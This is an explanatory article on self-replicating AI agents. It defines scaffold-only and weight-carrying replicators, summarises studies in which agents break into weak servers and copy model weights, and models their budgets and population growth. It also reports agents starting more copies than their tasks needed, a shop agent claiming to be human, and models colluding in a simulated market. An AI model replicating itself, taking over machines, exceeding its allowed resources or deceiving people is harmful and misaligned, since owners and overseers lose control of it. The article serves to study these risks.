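# Ecological and economic effects of self-replicating AI agents

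## What a self-replicating AI agent is and what is disputed about it

A self-replicating AI agent, or replicator, is a program that uses a language model to choose its actions and can set up working copies of itself, each able to do the same. Every copy needs a computer to run on and a language model to call, and somebody pays for both. A population of replicators would therefore need a steady source of income or computing power, which it could get by selling useful work, or by fraud, theft and using other people's machines without permission. The subject belongs partly to computer security, which studies how programs spread, and partly to ecology and economics, which study what happens when many competitors live off the same resources.

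### The parts of an agent

People use the word "agent" loosely. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, thinks of agents as "LLMs [large language models] calling tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training fixes and which determine how the model continues a given text. On its own, a model can only produce text, so to act it needs surrounding software, which engineers call scaffolding, to turn some of that text into commands.

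*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes the loop. The scaffolding first sends the model a prompt that states a goal and lists the available actions. The model writes out its reasoning and then an action. The scaffolding extracts that action from the text and executes it with a tool that runs code, operates a web browser, or hands part of the job to a second agent. It then adds the action and its outcome to the prompt, and the model reads the longer prompt and chooses another action. The model's weights don't change during this process, so whatever the agent has learned about its task is stored in the prompt.

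An agent that runs for weeks needs a memory that outlasts one session, and files provide it. OpenClaw, open-source agent software that began attracting wide interest in late January 2026, relies heavily on such files. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* explains that a set of text files in the agent's workspace gives the language model a persistent identity, a memory and a range of abilities. One of them, SOUL.md, describes the agent's personality, values and communication style, and the agent reads it at the start of every session.

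### What the agent copies

The pseudonymous writer eggsyntax (2026) pointed out in *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, that an OpenClaw-type agent needs to copy very little to replicate itself. The files that distinguish one such agent from another total about 50 KB. Anyone can download the rest of the software for free, and a commercial provider runs the model, which the agent calls over the internet.

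In the essay's harmless example, Alice tells her agent, BobClaw, to make a copy of itself at a hosting company. While she sleeps, the agent rents a server through her account, installs OpenClaw there, sends its files across and starts the new instance. The two agents then have the same personality and apparent goals. BobClaw is a scaffold-only replicator, meaning that it copies the small files that define it and calls a language model that someone else runs. eggsyntax calls this a "personality self-replicator".

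A weight-carrying replicator also copies or downloads the model's weights and runs the model itself. Much of the technical literature reserves the word "self-replication" for this. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), for instance, defines it as deploying a complete replica, with model weights, application code and runtime environment, on other machines without human supervision. BobClaw would not qualify because it does not transfer any weights.

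The weights of a model with 500 billion parameters, at two bytes each, fill a terabyte. Even if an agent's text files grow to a megabyte with a history and a to-do list, as *Personality Self-Replicators* allows, the weights are a million times larger. Over a slow home connection of 10 megabits per second, the text would take about a second to upload and the weights more than nine days.

Not every replicator would need a model that large. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study from the AI developer Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman (2026) looked particularly at models with 30 billion parameters or fewer. One had 9 billion, which take up 18 gigabytes at two bytes each. Zhou and Freeman also point out that the program does not have to carry its weights from machine to machine, because it can download them again from a public hub. This works only for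 agents built on an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. An agent built on a closed model would first have to get the weights out of the developer's systems, which eggsyntax considers quite difficult for the frontier models of early 2026.

A scaffold-only replicator is small, but it depends on a model provider and stops working if that provider refuses its calls and it cannot find another. A weight-carrying replicator does not need a provider, but every copy needs hardware that can run a model. eggsyntax expects the distinction to blur as open-weight models improve, since an agent that now calls a commercial model could later run an open one itself.

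There is some disagreement about the name, partly over what "itself" means when an agent copies itself. A commenter under the essay distinguished four possibilities: the weights, a persona, a single conversation, and the scaffolded system as a whole. The commenter argued that each could try to replicate, in a different way and with a different degree of fidelity. eggsyntax replied that "scaffolded system" suggests more has to be copied than really does, because an agent can replicate without copying the model or most of the scaffolding.

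Neither definition covers AI personas, meaning chatbot characters that spread because people post the prompts or conversations that produce them and other people try them out. The theoretical biologist alexwasburne, in *A Biologist's Guide to Self-Replicating AI*, observes that tools have always replicated through people, from the obsidian blade to the mobile phone. A persona replicates in roughly the way a knife design does, and it stops spreading when people lose interest. People may well help a self-replicating agent too, because it pays them, because it persuades them, or because they like the idea, and a person will normally have started the lineage. The agent still meets the definition if it could go on copying without them.

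### How the idea developed

The oldest relative of the self-replicating AI agent is the computer worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next with no human input. The Morris worm spread through the early internet in 1988, and in 2016 the Mirai botnet took over large numbers of cameras, routers and other household devices. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, therefore calls the AI version less novel than it seems, which is fair as far as spreading goes. But the programmer of an ordinary worm has to decide in advance which devices it can handle, whereas an AI agent could, according to Zhou and Freeman, work out how to handle unfamiliar devices on its own.

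*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) dates the modern form of the concern to July 2023. In that month METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems and then went by the name ARC Evals, proposed the idea of "autonomous replication and adaptation". Kinniment and colleagues, who worked there, counted a system as capable of it to the extent that it could do four things unaided:

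- make money, "for example through freelance work or cybercrime";
- turn money or other resources into more computing power;
- install its own weights and scaffolding on new systems, and improve itself;
- recognise when a strategy has failed and adopt another.

Half of that list is economic, and the example given for making money includes both an honest and a criminal trade. Kinniment and colleagues deliberately did not require a system to be able to steal its own weights, because they wanted a threshold that would still be informative if someone else had leaked or stolen the weights.

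They then built four simple agents on GPT-4 and Claude, the leading models at the time, and gave them twelve tasks, all of which they judged easier than real replication. The agents completed only the easiest of these, and the researchers judged them to be far from the threshold. That result is now out of date. Zhou and Freeman report that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and stronger models can complete replication from end to end in simplified tests.

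Most of this work concerned weight-carrying replicators. The scaffold-only case appeared in RepliBench (2025), a suite of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute, under the label "API only" (an API is the interface through which a program calls a provider's model). According to *Personality Self-Replicators*, RepliBench concentrates on copying weights but measures that ability separately from others, such as obtaining resources, so its results are relevant to both kinds of agent. A former member of the institute wrote in the comments that the team had analysed scaffold-only replication internally, and reported failing to get much discussion of it into the paper.

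*The Inevitable Evolution of AI Agents*, an essay written before OpenClaw appeared, argues that an agent that earns more than it spends can survive, that one that survives can replicate, and that agents that replicate will evolve. The essay presents its scenarios as parables and says explicitly that agents could not yet support themselves. eggsyntax learned of this essay and RepliBench only after publishing in March 2026, and credited first the essay and then RepliBench with having seen the problem earlier.

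A project called Moltbunker prompted eggsyntax's own essay. It advertised a network where agents could deploy and replicate themselves with no central gatekeeper. eggsyntax thought it was probably a cryptocurrency scam, and a commenter who looked into it found no working demonstration, but the essay's argument did not depend on the project being real. eggsyntax wrote that current models are well able to copy the files and start a new instance, and that free hosting exists, so the harder part is getting money over the longer run. If such agents did spread, people could try to stop them through the company that hosts the server, the provider of the model, the payment system, or security flaws in the agent software. By eggsyntax's account, these measures could work easily or hardly at all, and they would work worst against an agent on a decentralised host with an open-weight model.

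eggsyntax compares the likely damage to that of computer viruses, which cost money, time and trust without threatening civilisation. The comparison is less comforting than it sounds. Police forces from eight countries seized the servers of the Emotet malware in 2021, and within a year it was spreading again. Weight-carrying replicators worry eggsyntax more, because a model able to steal its own weights would be dangerous in other ways too, but scaffold-only ones need less skill and so should arrive sooner. In the discussion that followed, eggsyntax put the chance of serious harm from them during 2026 below 20%, leaving aside scams that humans start. One reason was that only a few companies then offered models good enough for long tasks, and those companies could cut the agents off.

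### One copy and a lasting population

A successful copy in a test shows that an agent can reproduce, but not that a population of such agents would last. For a population to last, "additions must outpace losses", as Crawley and Tanaka (2026) write in *Ecology of AI Agents*. Agents stop running when they exhaust their computing budget, lose access to a resource, or get caught and shut down. The loss rate is the share of agents that stop in a given period.

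An experiment that measures only how often agents succeed in copying themselves cannot show whether their population will grow, because that also depends on how many are lost. For example, if 10% of a population of 1,000 agents set up a working copy in an average week and 15% are lost, the population shrinks by 5% a week, to about 600 after ten weeks. With the same copying rate and a weekly loss rate of 5%, it grows to about 1,630.

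The count also depends on which systems qualify. Crawley and Tanaka include only active systems that can help to add others. Weights stored on a disk don't count, and a controlling program and its subagents count once if they act as one system. Crawley and Tanaka's population can also grow by recruiting AI systems that are already running, so in that respect it is broader than a population of replicators.

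Ecology already has terms for such questions, and alexwasburne, who has a doctorate in the mathematics of competition, says the same equations describe rival species and rival firms. A niche is a source of income or computing power that can support a kind of agent. The morning trade outside a railway station, for example, is a niche for coffee stalls. Carrying capacity is the number that a niche can support. If the station has enough customers for three stalls, a fourth will leave each stall with fewer customers until one stall closes.

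Fitness is the rate at which a kind of agent adds copies, net of losses, regardless of the agent's quality. If two coffee chains each have twenty shops, the one that opens ten a year and closes two is fitter than the one that opens three and closes none, even if the second has better coffee. The phrase "a kind of agent" is approximate for software, since eggsyntax expects replicators to split and combine freely, with no sharp boundaries between species.

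Positive-sum trade is voluntary exchange that leaves both sides better off. Exploitation is income taken at another's expense through fraud, theft, extortion or the use of computers without permission. The source of the money makes no immediate difference to the growth of a population of agents, because earned and stolen money can pay for the same servers.

Sources disagree about which of the two would support most replicators. A commenter under *Personality Self-Replicators* expects most of them to be agents that people are "actively happy to have around and trade with", but thinks the first, clumsy ones will mostly run scams. eggsyntax lists cryptocurrency scams, phishing and using up other people's computing power among the most foreseeable harms, and Crawley and Tanaka base their whole model on agents that break into computers to make room for more agents.

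## What an agent must earn to survive and copy itself

### One agent's budget

Whether a line of self-replicating agents grows depends on four quantities. An agent earns y per day and spends c per day on model calls, server rent and fees. A copy costs k, including seed money to cover its spending until its first income. The daily loss rate is m.

An agent that puts all its profit into copying saves y − c a day, so it can pay for a copy every k/(y − c) days. That is the same as (y − c)/k copies per agent per day. Subtracting the losses gives the daily growth rate of the population:

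g = (y − c)/k − m

The population grows when g is above zero, that is, when y − c is greater than m × k. If a share m of agents stops each day, an agent runs for 1/m days on average and makes a lifetime profit of (y − c)/m. The population therefore grows if this profit is larger than k, the cost of one copy. Agents that make a profit of $1 a day and last a month on average will still die out if each copy costs $40.

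An essay of parables written before OpenClaw appeared argued that profitable agents would replicate and evolve. In one invented example, an agent starts with $50 from its creator and looks for freelance programming work. Its first job, a web page with a sign-up form, pays $40 and costs $30 in model calls, leaving a $10 profit. The agent needs the profit from five such jobs to give a copy the same $50. At one job a day, growth before losses is 10/50, or 20% a day, so the number of agents grows only if fewer than 20% of them stop each day.

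That 20% is an upper limit, because the formula pools all agents' profits. If instead each agent has to save its own $50, and its savings disappear when it stops, it makes its first copy after five days, its second after ten, and so on. If a share s of agents survives each day, the chance of reaching the first copy is s⁵ and of reaching the second s¹⁰, and the expected number of copies over a lifetime is s⁵/(1 − s⁵). This equals one when s⁵ = 1/2, or s is about 0.87, so the population shrinks if more than about 13% of agents stop each day. The agent in the essay is instructed to copy itself only when it has more than $150. A new agent needs about ten jobs to make its first copy and about five more for each later one, which lowers the break-even loss rate to about 9%.

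If a client pays $40 only for finished work and the agent spends $30 on model calls either way, an agent that finishes a share p of its jobs makes an average of 40p − 30 dollars per job. It loses money if it finishes fewer than three quarters of them. A new copy that starts with $50 goes bankrupt if its first job fails, because the remaining $20 won't cover the model calls for a second. Bankruptcy is one of the ways agents stop, so a parent that gives its copies less money lowers k but raises m.

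### Running costs

Benchmarks that publish their costs give some idea of c. Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* (2026) covers a set of 30 programming tasks for Android apps. In the September 2026 edition, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, solved 28% of the tasks on average, at a cost of $375.70 for the whole set. That is about $12.50 per attempt, or about $45 per solved task when failed attempts are included. In the November edition, Claude Sonnet 5.5 at its highest effort setting solved 40% for $1,574.90, or about $131 per solved task.

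On these figures, an agent built on Astra would lose about $5 on every $40 job it completed. The comparison is rough, because nobody pays for benchmark tasks and they may well be harder than a web page with a sign-up form. Astra's runs, including the failed ones, also got 82% of the way to a complete solution on average, and some clients would pay for work that needs a little finishing. But any agent that works on its own has to pay for its failed runs, because nobody else is there to notice that it is stuck.

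In the same table, Astra took 7.9 hours to get through the 30 tasks, so it spent about $48 an hour, or more than $1,100 a day if it never pauses. Running a small model on rented hardware is much cheaper. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the rent of a single processor that can run a 27-billion-parameter model at $1 to $2 an hour, or $24 to $48 a day, and the rent of the two larger processors that a 122-billion-parameter model needs at $5 to $8 an hour. A weight-carrying replicator could therefore have a much smaller c than an agent that calls a leading commercial model, but it would have to find work that a weaker model can do.

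### What agents have earned

The best-known attempt to have an agent run a real business is Project Vend. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates the safety of AI systems, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, made up of a refrigerator, some stackable baskets and an iPad for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had to keep the shop stocked, set prices and avoid bankruptcy. It lost money. Anthropic reports that mischievous employees goaded Claudius into selling items, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss, and that it once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

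For the second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs upgraded the model and added another agent, a chief executive called Seymour Cash, to set goals and approve strategy. The Decoder reports that the shop then became profitable. Direct discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. The phase also exposed serious weaknesses in how the agents worked on their own.

This is evidence that an agent can learn not to give the stock away, or at least that its designers can learn to prevent it. It is weaker evidence about y − c, because Andon Labs handled the logistics, Anthropic provided the model and the premises, and the customers were Anthropic's own staff. A free-standing agent would have to pay for the logistics, model and premises from its revenue, and find its own customers.

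Andon Labs also runs a simulated version. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a model manages a vending machine business for a simulated year and is scored on its final balance, averaged over five runs. The model has to deal with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. In a competitive version, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival machines on a busy street and could email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

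That is about $31 a day over a year, before subtracting the money the business started with. If the money were real, it would roughly cover the rent on one of the cheaper processors in Air and colleagues' estimate, but Astra spent money on the Android tasks at a rate of more than $31 an hour. The simulation shows that current models can keep a small business going for a long time without ruining it, which Claudius could not do in its first phase. It is weaker evidence of what real customers would pay, since its customers are part of the software.

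Outside such experiments, people have set agents to earn money in prediction markets, through gig work, by launching cryptocurrency tokens and by applying for jobs. eggsyntax writes in *Personality Self-Replicators* that many of these attempts fail and some succeed, but that it is very hard to tell hype from reality. One product on offer is a guide to making money with OpenClaw. If such a guide sells, the income is real, but it comes from people who hope to earn money with agents, not from anything the agent does for them.

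Conway Research's Automaton is an open attempt to build a replicator. Its creator wants to make scaffold-only self-replicating agents and release them. According to eggsyntax, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin tried unsuccessfully to explain to him why this was a bad idea. Eggsyntax doesn't report any earnings for the project. An agent can be designed to support itself long before it earns enough to do so.

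Truth Terminal, a chatbot that Andy Ayrey set up to post on X, became rich without earning much ordinary income. The investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin in 2024. Later that year an anonymous person launched a token called Goatseus Maximus, the chatbot promoted it, and speculators pushed the token's total value above $1 billion for a time. In the budget above, Andreessen's gift is seed money and the rise of the token is a windfall. Both could pay for many copies once, but neither is a y that the copies could expect to earn themselves. A thousand chatbots each promoting a token would compete for the same speculators.

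eggsyntax argues that agents should generally be competitive at tasks within their abilities, because they can afford to work for much less than a human. This holds where the agent's cost per finished job is low, and the Android figures suggest that for difficult programming work it often isn't yet. For simpler work the argument is stronger. But there the client can also call the same model directly and pay nobody a margin.

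### The cost of a copy

For a scaffold-only replicator, k is nearly all seed money, because the files and software cost almost nothing to copy and a modest agent can run on free hosting. *Personality Self-Replicators* points out that some users have already given the agent a credit card number or left a browser logged in to a payment account, in which case someone else pays for the first copies.

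Such an agent may have to change models if a provider cuts it off, and its character may not survive the move. In an experiment in April 2026, researchers started with a persona on a version of GPT-4o that they had trained to support it. The persona described what a successor should preserve, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped to turn the description into 50 training conversations. The researchers trained an ordinary GPT-4o on these, then showed the original persona pairs of answers, one its own and one from the copy, and asked it to pick its own. It chose correctly in 29 of 50 cases, and in 26 of 50 against a copy on Llama, a model from another company. Both results are about what guessing would give.

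However, both copies had the persona's full text prompt. When the trained GPT-4o did not have it, the original told the two apart 49 times out of 50. An untrained GPT-4o with the same prompt misled the original even more often than the trained copies did. Most of what the original recognised therefore seems to have been in the text, which costs almost nothing to copy. The researchers arranged the training and no agent had to pay for anything, so the experiment provides evidence about how faithful a copy is but almost none about k.

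A weight-carrying replicator has to install and run a model on a new machine, and each attempt may fail. If an attempt costs *a* dollars and succeeds with probability *q*, a working copy costs *a/q* dollars on average. At a success rate of 6%, the agent needs about 17 attempts per copy, and at 81% it needs about 1.2. Research on replication has mostly measured *q*.

RepliBench divides self-replication into four areas: obtaining resources, getting a model's weights out of its developer's systems, installing them on other computers, and staying there. According to Air and colleagues' summary of the results, in 15 of 20 task families Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. RepliBench scores each task separately and does not test whether a model can complete the whole sequence. If the stages are independent, an agent with a 60% chance at each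 of four stages would complete all of them only 13% of the time.

Palisade Research, the security lab where Air and colleagues work, tested the full sequence by telling each agent to break into a server, copy a language model and its supporting software onto it, and start the model there. The researchers counted an attempt as a success if the new copy answered requests. The open-weight Qwen models copied their own weights. Claude and GPT models can't access theirs, so they installed a Qwen model instead, and their results measure skill at installing a replicator rather than strict self-replication.

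| Model | Gained full control of the server | Working copy | Working copy, counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 81% | 72% |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | 64% | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | 58% | 33% | 27% |

The rise from 6% to 81% in under a year has attracted the most attention. The improvement is in systems administration, since Opus 4 already broke into the server every time but then usually failed to transfer the weights or get the model running. An agent would need the same skills on a server it had rented honestly. Refusals also greatly reduce some models' success rates. GPT-5.4 produced a working copy in 33% of the attempts it agreed to make, but it refused more than half the time, so its overall rate was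 15%.

Copies could make further copies. In one run, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model copied itself along a chain of four machines on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first prompt. Air and colleagues put a single replication at 30 to 60 minutes, so the processor time for one attempt costs a dollar or two at their rental prices. The larger Qwen model had a lower success rate further down the chain, at 9% for the second step and 6% for the third, though each step used different servers.

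The targets were deliberately weak. Each server had one known type of flaw and none of the usual defences, the login details were within reach, and the prompt told the agent which machine to attack. The machine also needed enough graphics memory to run the model and room for up to 119 gigabytes of weights. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding machines with this capacity that are also reachable and badly protected, but they did not test this.

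An agent that runs on hacked machines pays no rent, so its growth rate is the number of successful copies per agent per day, minus m. Palisade built a public simulator that uses this rule and assumes an unlimited supply of targets. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that Opus produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours in the simulator, doubling every 53 minutes. Palisade calls this an upper limit. It is very generous to assume an unlimited supply of weakly defended servers with expensive processors, and without that supply growth would slow early. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Watkins, an outside expert, says that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not currently replicate itself because it needs too many resources.

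### Small models on cheap devices

Zhou and Freeman's study for Anthropic tried to get round the shortage of suitable machines by using weak but plentiful hardware. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, describes two separate experiments. In one, the researchers split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each, because no single box had enough memory to hold it. The model ran, but very slowly. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026), a partisan and hostile account, gives the speed as 0.39 tokens (word fragments) per second, or roughly half an hour for a page of text.

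In the other experiment, a program on one of eight simulated devices had to find the other seven, copy itself to them and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model to complete every step, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. According to Freedom Bunker, GLM-5.2 was too large for a TV box, so it ran on its own server and installed a much smaller model, a version of Llama, on the machines it reached. If so, the new copies could not have repeated what GLM-5.2 did, which matters for the definition of self-replication.

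Smaller models, which could run on such devices, completed parts of the job. *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, reports that a model with 9 billion parameters set up a working model on 8 of 9 types of device but could not complete the whole chain. Its success rate at the set-up task rose when earlier copies left it notes. Extrapolating from past progress, Anthropic expects a small model to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

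Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that Anthropic's own software launched the programs, that the researchers told them to spread, and that the target machines asked for no password. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," he wrote, as Nolan reports. His objection is fair against any claim that such a replicator exists, but it has less force against the narrower finding about set-up, because Zhou and Freeman left out the break-in on purpose, and Air and colleagues had shown that fairly small models can break into weakly secured targets.

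Anthropic expects a replicator of this kind to double every few days at best. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that parts of the process alone could take days on such hardware. The devices would also earn very little. *Anthropic предупреждает* estimates that 2 million of them have about as much computing power as 40 specialised AI chips. Even at $4 an hour per chip, near the top of Air and colleagues' range, this is worth under $4,000 a day, or about a fifth of a cent per device a day. The population could keep itself running on hardware that others pay for, but selling its computing power would not earn enough to buy better hardware. It would need another source of income, such as fraud. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* quotes Zhou and Freeman mentioning "a model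 that scams people for compute credits".

### Whether agents would spend their profit on copies

The formula for g assumes that an agent spends all its profit on copying itself. If it spends only a share a, the growth rate falls to a(y − c)/k − m. An agent that never copies itself leaves no descendants, however rich it gets. Palisade and Anthropic both instructed their agents to spread, so we can't learn anything about a from their results.

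In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how readily agents copy themselves without being told to. They put 21 models on a cluster of machines that closely resembled a commercial one and gave them ordinary operational work, such as keeping a service fast when many users arrived at once, which an agent could do by starting more copies of itself. Over half of the models showed a marked tendency to start more copies than the task required. This tendency was separate from the ability to self-copy, at least in this setting. Qwen-2.5-72b and Claude Sonnet 4 both succeeded in copying themselves every time, but Qwen started more copies than needed in all ten trials of the traffic task and Claude in none.

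The result is little evidence of whether an agent with money would found a colony. The agents in this test were adding capacity to a service they had been told to maintain, on machines that someone else was paying for. When Zhang and colleagues told one of them, OpenAI's o4-mini, not to use up the cluster's resources, the share of trials in which it copied itself fell from 90% to 20%. Air and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its own evaluations, even as measured ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. For now, a would probably be close to zero unless a person adds a sentence to the agent's files telling it to copy itself. The agent in the parable has this instruction from the start.

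### Loss rates

Nobody has measured m for a population of replicators, so the available figures come from ordinary intrusions. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days before a company detects an intruder. If owners removed each copy as soon as they found it, the population would lose about 7% a day. According to *Anthropic предупреждает*, internet providers cleared 92% of the Mirai botnet in 14 days, which is about 16% a day. At that rate of removal, a population that doubled every four days before losses would slowly shrink, but one that doubled every three days would still grow.

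An honest scaffold-only agent is less at risk from clean-ups, since it may be doing nothing that anyone wants to stop. eggsyntax points out that it would look like any other web application that calls a language model. Its main risks are running out of money and losing its account with a model provider. If all the copies call the same model, a single decision by one company can end them all on the same day, and an average loss rate doesn't show this risk.

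### The tightest constraint, and what cheaper models would change

The profit y − c limits the growth of agents that live by honest work today. Copying costs little and is well within the ability of current models, and an agent with a dependable profit could bear a modest loss rate. But we don't yet have good evidence of agents that cover all their own costs from ordinary customers, month after month. Agents that take over other people's machines are limited instead by the hardware that capable models need. Strong models can already do the copying but need scarce hardware, while the small models that fit on plentiful hardware can't yet do the whole job.

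Cheaper models lower c, but they help honest replicators only if the price of their work or the cost of setting up a copy falls by a different proportion. If the cost of model calls in the example halves from $30 to $15 and nothing else changes, the $40 job leaves a profit of $25. The agent can then pay for a copy every two days, and by the simple formula its line can survive a loss of up to 50% a day. But the client and every rival can buy the cheaper model too. If the price of the job also halves, to $20, the profit is only $5, a copy takes ten days, and the line can survive a loss of just 10% a day. If the seed money halves as well, that limit returns to the original 20%, because multiplying y, c and k by the same number leaves g unchanged.

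This doesn't apply to an agent on stolen hardware. Progress in small models raises q for such an agent and lets more machines hold a copy, and falling prices for honest work don't cancel the gain. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in his newsletter *Import AI 467* on a prototype by researchers at the University of Toronto and elsewhere that runs its language model on the machines it has broken into, so its victims supply the computing power for the next attack. Better open-weight models would also lower m, because no provider could cut the agent off, although the same models can help defenders find and repair the flaws it depends on.

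## How a population of agents grows or dies out

### Exponential growth and carrying capacity

In the budget formula, (y − c)/k is the number of copies that each agent sets up per day, and m is the daily loss rate. Ecologists call these the birth rate, b, and the death rate, d. If both rates stay the same however many agents there are, a population of N agents changes each day by

dN/dt = (b − d)N

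A population that starts with N(0) agents has N(0)e^((b − d)t) agents after t days, where e is about 2.718. The freelance agent that makes $10 a day and pays $50 for a copy has a b of 0.20. If d is 0.15, the population grows exponentially at about 5% a day and doubles every two weeks. At that rate, one agent would become a million in about nine months.

No niche has room for that. If customers pay $1 million a year in total for a certain kind of work, and each agent costs $1,000 a year, the niche supports 1,000 agents:

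K = yearly income of the niche / yearly cost per agent

The carrying capacity, K, is the number of agents a niche can support, given its revenue and the cost of keeping each place filled. That cost has to include replacements. Suppose an agent costs $400 a year to run and lasts a month on average, and a copy costs $50. Keeping one place filled takes twelve copies a year, or $600, which brings the total to $1,000. A niche with $1 million a year in revenue would then support 1,000 agents. If agents lasted two months, the total would be $700 and the same niche would support about 1,430. The loss rate therefore affects both how fast a population grows and how large it can get.

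The carrying capacity K is much smaller for agents that run a large model on their own hardware. *The Next Ecology*, a forum post, estimates that the hardware for running a frontier model costs about $1 million. If it lasts five years, that is $200,000 a year before electricity, so a niche that brings in $1 million a year can pay for at most five such clusters, though several agents could share one.

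The simplest equation with a ceiling is the logistic equation:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

Here r is b − d, the growth rate in an empty niche. Growth per agent falls linearly as the niche fills and reaches zero at K. With r = 0.05 per day and K = 1,000, a population of 10 gains about one agent every two days, a population of 500 gains 12.5 a day, and a population of 900 gains 4.5 a day. The population takes about 92 days to grow from 10 agents to 500 and another 44 to reach 900.

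If the loss rate stays at 15% a day, each freelance agent's profit falls from $10 to $7.50 a day as the niche fills. At carrying capacity, the agents still make money, but they need all of it to replace those that stop, since $7.50 is 15% of the cost of a copy.

### Why most small populations die out

These equations describe averages, so they are poor at predicting what happens to a single agent. A founder may lose its account before it has copied itself, ending its line however good its prospects were. A birth–death process models each copy and each loss as a random event.

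Let x be the probability that the line of one founder eventually dies out. The next event in the founder's life is a loss with probability d/(b + d) or a copy with probability b/(b + d). After a copy there are two agents, and both their lines have to die out, which happens with probability x² if they are independent. So

x = d/(b + d) + x² × b/(b + d)

The solutions for x are 1 and d/b. If b is no larger than d, extinction is certain. If b is larger, x is d/b, and the probability that the lines of n independent founders all die out is (d/b)ⁿ. With b = 0.20 and d = 0.15, that probability is 75% for one founder and about 6% for ten.

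Most of these extinctions happen early. In the example, 54% of lines die out within ten days and 70% within thirty. Once a line reaches 50 agents, its chance of dying out through ordinary bad luck is less than one in a million. After 100 days, only a quarter of the lines survive, with an average of about 590 agents each. The average over all lines, including the extinct ones, is about 150. Anyone who looks only at surviving populations will therefore overestimate how fast such agents normally spread.

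The formula gives the same result whether ten founders start together or one after another. If a kind of agent can grow at all, people who keep releasing it will probably start a lasting population before long, even though most single releases fail. But repeated releases don't help agents that earn too little to make b larger than d, and there is little evidence so far that honest agents earn enough.

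### Many poor copies or one rich one

A parent agent with a fixed budget can make a few well-funded copies or many poorly funded ones. Making many copies quickly works better in an empty niche, but in a full niche each newcomer has to take resources from established competitors, so it helps to start with more funding. Ecologists call selection for fast reproduction r-selection and selection for competitive ability K-selection, after the two constants in the logistic equation.

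In the LessWrong discussion of *Personality Self-Replicators*, a commenter imagined a parent agent with one ether, a unit of cryptocurrency, to pass on. The parent could give it all to one child, which could then pay for about 500 million tokens of model use before having to support itself, or divide it among 100 children, which could each pay for about 5 million. The commenter expected r-selection, in which parents produce many offspring and invest little in each, partly because copying is cheap and partly because today's agents are bad at keeping control of their money, so a line that depends on one child ends if somebody drains that child's wallet.

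The advantage can be large. Suppose, for illustration, that the rich child has a 90% chance of becoming self-supporting and each of the hundred poor children has a 5% chance. On average, five of the poor children survive. If their outcomes are independent, the chance that all hundred fail is about 0.6%, compared with 10% for the rich child.

Funding a hundred children with 5 million tokens each works only if that is enough for a child to find an income. If an agent needs 10 million, all hundred fail, and the parent should have funded fifty with 10 million each. eggsyntax thought that the same environment could also support K-strategists, perhaps later. That seems likely once niches fill up, since a new agent may then need savings and a reputation before anyone hires it.

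The advantage of having a hundred poor children also depends on their failing independently of one another. As the commenter noted, the other 99 are safe as long as the trick that emptied one wallet doesn't work on them. But copies that share a model and a set of files will tend to fall for the same trick. Suppose there is a 20% chance that one flaw, or one decision by a model provider, ends every copy. The rich child's line then fails 28% of the time, and the hundred poor children all fail 20.5% of the time. The advantage drops from seventeenfold to about 1.4-fold, and extra copies cannot bring the risk below 20%.

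Shared weaknesses can also make a large population shrink. A population that grows 5% a day multiplies about 77-fold in 89 days. If a provider uses a shared weakness to find and remove 99% of the agents every 90th day, the population ends each 90-day cycle about 23% smaller than it began.

### When cooperation creates a critical population size

In the models so far, additional agents never help one another, but some animals do better in groups. In 1932 the ecologists Allee and Bowen found that goldfish exposed to colloidal silver survived longer in a group than alone. Ecologists call this kind of benefit an Allee effect. With a strong Allee effect, a population shrinks if it is below a certain size and grows if it is above that size.

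Crawley and Tanaka applied the idea in October 2026 to their population of intruding agents. They start with agents that work separately, and use five quantities:

- N is the number of active agents;
- τ (tau) is the average time that an attempt to add agents takes;
- q is the probability that one agent's attempt succeeds;
- κ (kappa) is the average number of agents that a successful attempt adds per existing agent taking part;
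- μ (mu) is the share of existing agents that stop during a period of length τ.

In each period, N agents add κqN new ones on average and lose μN. This gives

τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

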